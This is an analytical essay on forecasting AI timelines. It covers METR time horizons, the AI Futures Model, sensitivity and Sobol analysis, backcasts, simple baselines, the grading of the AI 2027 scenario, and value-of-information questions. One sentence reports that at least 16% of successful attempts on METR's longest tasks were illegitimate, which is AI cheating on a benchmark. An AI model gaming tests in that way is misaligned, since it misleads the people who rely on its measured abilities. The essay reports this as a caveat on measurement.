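| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

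The agreement here is weaker evidence than the agreement in August, because several methods start from information about a single company and some of them extend the same burst of progress. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if it proves temporary, all the methods that extend it will be wrong.

The filtered model needs particular caution. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of runs would have reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only those runs is the right way to update if the model is sound and only its inputs were uncertain, but if the equations are wrong, the surviving runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. The results also depend on the choice of filter, and the dates moved later when the modellers also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

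The commentator Zvi accepted METR's findings but not the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that these people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, noting that Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

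If public information already pointed to the November revision, the August forecast had not made full use of the evidence, which is a more damaging objection than the complaint that the forecast keeps changing. The dates for coding automation and research automation had moved earlier in three successive updates, as they would if the modellers were adjusting too slowly, but three updates go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Information about unreleased models was also new to most people outside the companies. The November revision did respond to evidence, as a good forecast should, but its size is harder to justify when the key figure could plausibly be 1.2.

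### Naam's argument from workplace data

How close AI is to replacing researchers depends partly on what it can do in ordinary work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that data from inside AI companies contradict the extrapolated time horizons. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Time horizons inferred from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, or about six to nine hours. The graph published with the AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high.

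The OpenAI figure is plausible. METR's S-shaped curve, fitted to the company's October success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. The tidiness of METR's tasks may explain some of the rest.

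The modellers had partly allowed for this. Lifland's 2025 threshold on METR's scale was 20 times the horizon he thought real work would require. Kokotajlo's later requirement of one year is more exposed to Naam's criticism. If real horizons are 33 times shorter than measured ones, one working year on METR's scale corresponds to about 60 hours, or a week and a half, of real work. A company might not replace all its programmers with an AI that can usually be trusted with tasks of that length.

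Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon close a large gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. So his argument depends mainly on the rate of growth, and he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If growth stays that slow, the extrapolated dates are far too early. But those four months cover only about one doubling on the forecast trend, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks of the same length as it improves, which would make its progress look slower.

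Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to the company catching up with its rivals, which would fit METR's lower estimate for all developers. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much was due to AI. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so both findings can be right if other inputs mattered.

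Short workplace horizons don't rule out a large speed-up, because AI can help researchers a great deal without finishing long tasks alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do the work without human researchers, so its arrival depends on how quickly AI improves at long, poorly specified tasks. OpenAI's monthly success rates measure that improvement more directly than Anthropic's benchmark scores.

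## Testing a model: sensitivity analysis, backcasts and simple baselines

Companies rarely publish data like OpenAI's success rates, but some tests need only the model and the public record. A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and measures how far the forecast date moves. A backcast gives the model the earlier part of the record and compares its predictions with the rest. A model should also beat a simple baseline. The AI 2027 scenario made dated predictions for 2025 and 2026, which its authors have begun to grade.

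### Changing one input or all of them

The simplest sensitivity analysis starts with every input at its best guess. The modeller moves one input from the low end of its range to the high end, notes how the forecast date changes, resets the input and goes on to the next.

Take a model that divides a distance by a speed. The gap in effective compute is 10 to 14 orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by 0.56 to 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. (These rates are the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra forecast and the 10.7-fold growth that followed.)

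| What changes | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gap, with growth at 0.795 | 12.6 years | 17.6 years | 5.0 years |
| Only growth, with the gap at 12 | 11.7 years | 21.4 years | 9.8 years |
| Both | 9.7 years | 25.0 years | 15.3 years |

The growth rate affects the forecast about twice as much as the gap does, but the gap's effect depends on the value at which the modeller fixes the growth rate. Varying the gap across its range shifts the forecast by 7.1 years at the slow rate and 3.9 years at the fast rate.

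Changing one input at a time can also miss a large effect. Suppose two research routes lead to a milestone, and each should take 5 years but might take 20. The milestone arrives when the faster route succeeds. If only one route is slow, the date doesn't move, so neither appears to matter, but if both are slow, the milestone comes 15 years later.

The remedy is to draw all the inputs at random together, as a Monte Carlo simulation does, and then work out how much of the spread in dates comes from each. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

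$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

$Y$ is the date and $X_i$ is one input. The modeller fixes $X_i$ at one value, averages the date over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of $X_i$. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. If the inputs are independent, it is also the share of the variance the modeller could expect to remove by learning $X_i$ exactly.

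In the example with the gap and the growth rate, if every value in each range is equally likely, the wait has a standard deviation of 3.1 years. The growth rate has a first-order index of 77% and the gap 23%, and their interaction accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Learning the growth rate would cut the standard deviation to about 1.5 years, while learning the gap would only cut it to 2.8. In the example with two routes, if each is equally likely to take 5 or 20 years, each has a first-order index of one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the routes, which first-order indices don't measure.

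These percentages depend on the ranges, which the modeller usually chose. If the range for the gap is changed to 8 to 16 orders of magnitude, its index rises to 53% and growth's falls to 45%, without any new evidence about AI. An input will therefore look unimportant if the modeller is wrongly sure of its value. The growth of algorithmic efficiency would have looked unimportant in the biological anchors report, which gave it a single value.

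### What sensitivity analysis shows about the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has published a basic sensitivity analysis of its model, and the model's website has sliders for the five inputs that matter most. The most contentious input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this input alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

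AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports a milder change that Kokotajlo tried. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching to plain exponential growth in time horizons delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also setting the doubling time to about four months gave a date of 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that the other inputs should stay the same. Someone who becomes convinced that growth is exponential is interpreting time horizons differently and may also want a different required horizon, which this test holds fixed.

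METR's response was to build a model without the troublesome input. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and METR's has 8. It leaves out time horizons and estimates directly what fraction $f$ of AI research tasks AI can do:

$$f = \sigma\big(v(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

$CS$ is the effective compute of the best AI, $E$ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation then spreads. When AI can do a fraction $f$ of the tasks, people do only the remaining ones, so they work through them $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. METR assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which makes this factor 1.33 to 2. The median date for 99% automation was 2032.

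Two inputs accounted for most of the delay in the slower runs. One is $1/v$, which METR put between 1.5 and 4.2. To go from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute must grow by a factor of $99^{1/v}$, which is about 1,000 if $1/v$ is 1.5 and about 240 million if it is 4.2. The other is how quickly further gains in software efficiency become harder to find. METR concluded that a date after 2036 would require high values of both.

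That result is useful because it shows which two numbers to debate. But METR describes the ranges as "basically educated guesses", gathered from other models and from asking around. METR also suggests that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The model can't estimate the chance of either, because it takes future growth in computing and the human workforce as given.

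A sensitivity analysis can't vary something that isn't in the model's equations. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the AI 2027 time-horizon model to December 2031 in the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of this shift to new parameter estimates, another to slower expected growth in computing and staff, and about two to giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can do all the coding. It attributes the remaining year to adding computing power for experiments as an input to research. Varying the old model's inputs one by one would not have revealed this effect, because none of them represented experiments.

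### The RE-Bench ceiling test

The range of values an analyst tests can also hide how much a forecast depends on an assumption. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of 2 for their S-shaped curve for RE-Bench, with a target score of 1.5. They also tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target, and reported that the forecast hardly changed.

titotal pointed out why. Every ceiling they tried was well above 1.5, so the curve was certain to get there. With a ceiling of 1.4, it never would. On a curve with ceiling $L$ and steepness $k$, the time needed to climb from 0.6, the best score in early 2025, to 1.5 is

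$$t = \frac{1}{k}\left[\ln\frac{1.5}{L-1.5} - \ln\frac{0.6}{L-0.6}\right]$$

As $L$ falls towards 1.5, the first term goes to infinity. The table shows the effect if all the curves start with the same score and pace, scaled so that a ceiling of 2 gives a wait of one year.

| Assumed ceiling | Wait for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 11 months |
| 2.0 | 12 months |
| 1.75 | 14 months |
| 1.55 | 21 months |
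| 1.51 | 29 months |
| 1.4 | Never |

The ceiling matters, but someone who saw only the top three rows would reasonably conclude that it doesn't, because their results differ by just three months.

The data couldn't determine the ceiling either, because early scores contain almost no information about where an S-shaped curve will stop. When titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling, the best-fitting curve had already almost levelled off at a score far below that of the best humans, a result titotal didn't believe. The ceiling of 2 was a judgment that AI would comfortably surpass the best people on these tasks. That judgment may well have been right, but varying the ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 didn't test it.

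### Holding back data

A backcast compares a model's predictions with past events, whereas a sensitivity analysis compares the model's own outputs under different assumptions. The analyst picks a cut-off date, fits the model to the data before it, predicts what came next and measures the error. The analyst then moves the cut-off forward by one observation and repeats the process until the data run out.

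Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this method to eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. The main test was how well each curve predicted the next six months. Epoch AI used four measures of progress, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best and there was no sign of acceleration.

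The test showed that progress had sped up, at least in programming and mathematics, but not which curve was right. Epoch AI reran the comparison with individual observations left out, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. Several faster-than-linear curves qualified on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Success at six months is also weak evidence of accuracy in the distant future. The two curves that titotal fitted to METR's data differ by only about 15% half a year ahead but are far apart after four years. The pair of straight lines also benefited from hindsight. In early 2024, when the test on METR's data begins, nobody had released a reasoning model, so a forecaster would have had no reason to plan for a second line.

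A short, noisy record can reveal little about whether progress is accelerating. In a made-up example, an analyst has 11 AI systems spread evenly over six years, and each measured horizon is typically off by a factor of two. The true number of doublings after $t$ years includes a term $0.1t^2$, which represents gradual acceleration. The analyst's estimate of that 0.1 will have a standard error of about 0.095, so the analyst would have to allow for both no acceleration and almost three times the true amount. Measuring twice as many systems over the same period would reduce the error by about 30%. Spreading the 11 systems over twelve years would reduce it by 75%, but the analyst would have to wait for the longer record.

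A backcast can expose a contradiction even when it doesn't decide between curves, as one did with the research speed-up in the AI 2027 model. According to titotal's calculation, the published equation gives a speed-up factor of 1 in 2022 only if the superhuman coder makes research 1.17 times as fast, instead of 8.5 times.

Some models cannot be tested against past data. METR would like to check its eight-parameter model on data from before 2026 but considers this probably impossible. The model's main effect is AI doing AI research, which hardly happened before 2025. Every model in which a feedback loop brings the date forward has the same problem.

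### Does complexity help?

If data are too scarce to test a complicated model, a simple one might be better. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, reviews 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from other fields, published in 32 papers. It counts a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it. The evidence did not favour complexity on balance in any of the papers, and complexity raised the average error by 27% in the 25 papers that gave figures.

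The forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis began running in 1982 have had more mixed results. Entrants forecast many time series, such as sales or prices, without seeing the final values. In the first competitions, elaborate statistical methods did no better on the whole than simple ones like exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent values more weight.

The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 time series. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was about 10% more accurate than a simple average of three smoothing methods. The entries that relied on machine learning alone all did worse than that average. The fifth, in 2020, used sales data from Walmart. Machine learning won, with an error more than 20% below that of the best simple benchmark, though only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark.

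Complex methods did better when they had plenty of data to learn from. The Walmart data contained tens of thousands of related series, so a method could use sales of one product to help predict sales of another. An AI forecaster has only a few dozen measured systems to learn from, and no example of another technology that automated its own development. This evidence suggests that a timeline model with 33 parameters should have to outperform a much simpler one before anyone relies on it.

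There is still a good argument for elaborate timeline models. The competitions mostly reward predicting that a familiar pattern will continue, while people build these models because they expect the pattern to break. Extending a trend line can't account for AI that does its own research. But no competition has tested whether the extra equations capture that change correctly.

### METR's exponential as a baseline

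The obvious simple baseline is METR's own extrapolation, in which the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. It leaves out both slower growth in computing power and staff and AI's help with research. Because these omissions bias the forecast in opposite directions, the extrapolation can be more accurate than its crude assumptions suggest.

Enough time has passed to check the AI 2027 model against later data. The model started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. By April 2026 the leading model was Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours.

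| Forecast made from the 15-minute starting point | 80% horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019, doubling every 207 days | 1 hour |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 2 hours |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, before any help from AI | 2.6 hours |
| Measured | 4 hours |

METR's original baseline was too slow by a factor of four, and the AI 2027 curve came closer. Most of the improvement came from the shorter doubling time and only a little from the shape of the curve. (The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in between. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.)

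Kwa and colleagues mentioned in the original paper that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that this suspicion rested on six data points. Forecasters who gave it little weight underestimated progress. In early 2026 the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at about 12 hours, while the old trend implied between six and seven for that month. Cotra's next article was titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

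Since then the baseline trend has become faster and harder to check. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's October fit showed horizons doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure after finding a mistake in its calculation. The longest tasks are also vulnerable to cheating. METR reviewed successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and found that at least 16% were illegitimate.

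Some forecasters infer time horizons from other benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's capabilities index to estimate the horizons of Claude Mythos Preview, and got about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. The measured 80% horizon was 4 hours, within a factor of two of his estimate. The tasks used for that measurement can't test the 50% estimate, because the longest takes 30 hours.

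To turn the baseline into a date for the Automated Coder, a forecaster still has to assume what time horizon it requires. From 4 hours in April 2026, with a doubling every 129 days, AI reaches one working month in early 2028, one working year in mid-2029 and three working years around the start of 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast that April was mid-2028, with a requirement of one year. The AI Futures Model and Kokotajlo's own judgment therefore made the date about one year earlier than the straight-line baseline did. Moving the doubling time to the edge of METR's confidence interval changes the baseline date by roughly the same amount.

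### A baseline for people who know nothing about AI

A different sort of baseline ignores the technology. Davidson asked in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) what someone should expect who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and hadn't succeeded. Each year counts as a trial. If the chance of success in the first year was $p$, then after $n$ failures the chance for the next year is

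$$\frac{1}{1/p + n}$$

and the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{1/p - 1 + n + m}$$

Every failure lowers the estimate a little. Davidson's central value for $p$ was 1 in 300, and values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 seemed reasonable. At the end of 2020, with 64 failures on record, these give the following chances of AGI by the end of 2036:

| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036 |
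|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |

The largest answer is six times the smallest, and the difference comes only from $p$. Davidson based the range for $p$ on how often ambitious research fields reach their goals and how often transformative technologies appear, which are sensible but loose comparisons. The definition of a trial is also a choice. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in all the research ever done, or in the computing available, a year of fast growth counts as several trials. Davidson's overall estimate, which gave weight to such definitions, was about 8% by 2036.

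So this baseline also contains judged inputs, but they are few and easy to see. It is mainly useful for checking intuitions. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036 has to explain what they know about AI that justifies a probability several times the baseline's.

For late 2026 there is plenty of such knowledge, but the baseline can't use it. With 70 failures and ten years left, the figure in the middle row of the table falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. AI's achievements over the past six years don't change the calculation, because none of them counts as a success. Any model that makes sensible use of time horizons should beat this baseline, so doing so is only weak evidence that a model is good.

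### Surveys as a baseline

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose a trend or a first-year probability could use the average opinion of experts, but that average depends on the wording of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked two similar questions, one about every task and one about every occupation, and the median answers were 2047 and 2116. Convergence Analysis reports a gap of more than 60 years between the two answers in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The AI Futures Project adds that the answers also depended heavily on whether experts were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year at which it became 50% likely.

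New evidence has changed the answers less than the wording of the question has. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median answer to the first question moved from 2060 to 2047. That 13-year shift is less than a fifth of the gap between the two questions' medians. Anyone can therefore make a model look bold or cautious relative to expert opinion by choosing which wording to compare it with.

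Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 89 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term questions, gave a median 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe AGI existed by 2030. AI specialists gave 9%. On the logarithmic score, the specialists will beat the superforecasters by 3.2 bits if Bostrom does believe this by 2030 and trail them by 0.1 bits if he doesn't. The superforecasters have the better general record, but it doesn't cover forecasts this far ahead.

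### How AI 2027's predictions were graded

AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario includes predictions that can be checked before any milestone arrives. In February 2026, the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It estimated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means reality was on schedule and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

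| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | 0 to 2 months |

Most of the qualitative predictions came true. AI agents that could order a meal or edit a spreadsheet appeared but had trouble attracting users, while coding agents spread quickly. Some of the predictions were easy to make, as the authors admit, and a few described things that were already happening at the time.

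The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while taking the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew almost on schedule. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because it considers computing power a weaker indicator of progress than AI's abilities. That is a fair reason, but counting each prediction equally would have made the result look considerably better.

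For time horizons, the result depended on which forecast was used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulated run that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027. It advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the steeper line on the scenario's website, but that line contained an error.

The score for AI's effect on research was harder to interpret. The scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, because it was written before METR published the trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. The forecasters' estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, so there seemed to have been no progress. AI Futures Project (2026) says this score was arguably too harsh, since AI's help had clearly grown over the year. A single measure of pace can't distinguish an error in the starting level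 from slow progress.

The August 2026 update put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the apparent improvement comes from grading a different set of predictions. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing for late 2025. It also recorded new misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government has combined the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, but the update reported no sign of that.

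By November, AI's speedup of research, which had been the quantity furthest behind schedule in the summer, appeared to be ahead. Lifland, whom Zvi quotes, wrote that if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right, AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

### What "70 to 90% of the pace" can support

The authors turn a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, which implies that the scenario puts it around the start of 2027. At 90% it would arrive around the end of February 2027, and at 70% around September. February's lowest figure, 58%, would give March 2028. The choice of average therefore moves the date by up to a year, which is tolerable for a forecast of this kind.

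The stretching itself is harder to justify. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly concern revenue, computing power and benchmark scores, which had been rising for years. The scenario is famous for its later predictions, that AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year. Being roughly right about revenue is some evidence that the authors understand the industry, but very weak evidence about whether automated research leads to superintelligence in one year, in ten or not at all.

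A baseline would help show how impressive the early predictions were. The AI Futures Project provides a partial one, a survey of other forecasters' predictions for the end of 2025. The forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and the actual score was 81%, so they were too optimistic, as the scenario had been. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while the scenario was close on the leading company's revenue. On these two quantities, the scenario did at least as well as the forecasters. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 would have done much worse.

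A constant pace is also the wrong summary for a forecast in which growth accelerates. The typical simulated run that closely matched METR's measurements in February has an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days from Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, they will be at about 17 hours by then and won't reach 120 hours until the end of 2027. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, progress would then have run at about 64% of the forecast pace, even though growth never slowed. That percentage will keep falling unless progress accelerates as much as the scenario assumed, because a superexponential curve rises ever further above a steady exponential one.

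## What to do without a trusted date: smaller questions and robust decisions

Readers could grade the AI 2027 scenario within a year because it made predictions about 2025 and 2026 as well as about superintelligence. Other forecasters can also look for near-term questions whose answers would change their long-range forecasts. People who have to act before the answers arrive can work out how much their decision depends on the forecast date.

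### Turning a distant date into nearer questions

A forecast that gives only a date can't be checked until that date arrives. Anthropic, for example, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but says it would have been better to include intermediate ones. The article describes what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely, and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

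A near-term question helps only if its answer is uncertain and would change what the forecaster believes about the distant question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding such questions for the Forecasting Research Institute. They applied it to whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the method works for any milestone.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more specific and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. Most then did the same for about 2050 and 2070, which produced a series of increasingly strong warning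 signs. From these events, the researchers wrote 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

### Measuring how informative a question is

Let $U$ be the distant event and $c$ a "yes" to the nearer question. McCaslin and colleagues define the question's value of information as

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

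$D$ is relative entropy, here between the forecast after the answer and the forecast before it. The VOI is therefore the improvement in logarithmic score that forecasters expect from learning the answer. It can't exceed the improvement from learning $U$ itself, which for an event with probability $p$ is

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Dividing VOI by $H$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the question should remove.

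Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. One question is whether OpenAI's agents will complete at least 70% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks by the end of 2027, compared with 35% in October 2026. The forecaster gives this a 50% chance, and would raise the 40% forecast to 65% after a yes or lower it to 15% after a no. Answering this question would remove about 20% of the uncertainty on average. Another question is whether an AI company will dismiss all its human researchers by the end of 2027. A yes would raise the forecast to 95% but has only a 2% chance, and a no would hardly change the forecast, so answering this question would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty on average. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, which often score badly for this reason.

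### What the experiment found

Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set, and rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were rated more informative than every question from the sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

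The comparison favours the interview questions, because nobody chose the popular questions for what they could reveal about extinction. Even the best interview question removed only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of similar events.

With only eight people, one unusual answer can decide a question's rank. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would cut large numbers of people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the formula, that answer scores 25%. The average for all eight was 3.55%, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

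The interview questions' advantage over popular questions may not hold for people who worry more about AI. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts, whose average estimate of the probability of extinction was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The experts found a Metaculus question about human–machine parity before 2040 more informative than all but two of the 11 interview questions they rated. But only four to six experts answered each question, so this evidence is weak too.

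A question's value of information (VOI) also depends on the forecaster's own probabilities, which may be wrong. In August 2026, for example, a question about the 1.7-fold speed-up would have had a low VOI because the speed-up seemed so unlikely, yet it was the main reason for the November revision. Forecasters who are overconfident about the near future will overlook some of the questions whose answers could correct them, so it helps to have people who disagree propose the questions.

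The procedure was laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They also plan to check, once questions start to resolve in 2030, whether people change their minds as they said they would.

### What recent panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's later figure for the same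 model, 4 hours, is above all three medians.

The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If horizons double every 129 days, as in METR's October estimate, going from 3 hours to 8 takes about six months. Panellists who saw most of the progress they had expected over eight months happen in three weeks have reason to revisit their long-range dates, though one badly missed forecast doesn't show that those dates are wrong.

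Broad questions about the distant future give people much less to react to. The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040. On its scale, 8 means an impact comparable to that of electricity, and 9 to that of agriculture. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

The panel's median expert date for AGI was 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and the date with even odds falls in the late 2050s, so a headline that gives only the year overstates the experts' confidence. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

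The panellists were also forecasting the panel's opinion, since the question resolves when most of them agree that AGI exists. Questions worded this way are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of an earlier survey in *Introducing LEAP* because of an error about one such question, and titotal published a full explanation of the mistake.

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume a different condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. To get an overall forecast, a reader has to average the probabilities with and without a slowdown, weighting each by how likely that case is. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 55% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If a slowdown has a 20% chance, the overall probability is 46%. A forecaster can therefore think the milestone is more likely than not to arrive in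 2027 if there is no slowdown, but less likely than not overall.

The condition is useful because forecasts can influence events. Lifland and colleagues published theirs together with a call for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to one, an unconditional forecast of 2027 would turn out wrong because people had listened to it. But a slowdown would make the conditional forecast impossible to score, and forecasters who were simply mistaken could blame a minor regulation. They can prevent this by defining a substantial slowdown in advance. They can also treat the chance of a slowdown as a near-term question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

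Conditional forecasts can also show whether a better date would settle a disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters how likely each scenario was and what the US economy would look like in each. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, they expected annual growth of 3.5%, and they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62% today.

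Two economists might disagree about growth because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects on the economy. Karger and colleagues found that the second reason accounted for more of the disagreement. Someone planning pensions or taxes for 2050 would therefore still face most of the experts' disagreement even if everyone agreed on how fast AI will improve.

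### The dispute over acting on flawed models

titotal had technical objections to the AI 2027 timelines model, but objected most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". In physics, titotal's own field, researchers take a model seriously if it has a strong conceptual justification or matches existing data. titotal thought the AI 2027 model had neither, and that even its very wide intervals were far too narrow. The advice was to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire if AI turned out very differently.

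Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. They think people would rely on intuition alone without models, and that using both is better. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects the games to predict how a war would go.

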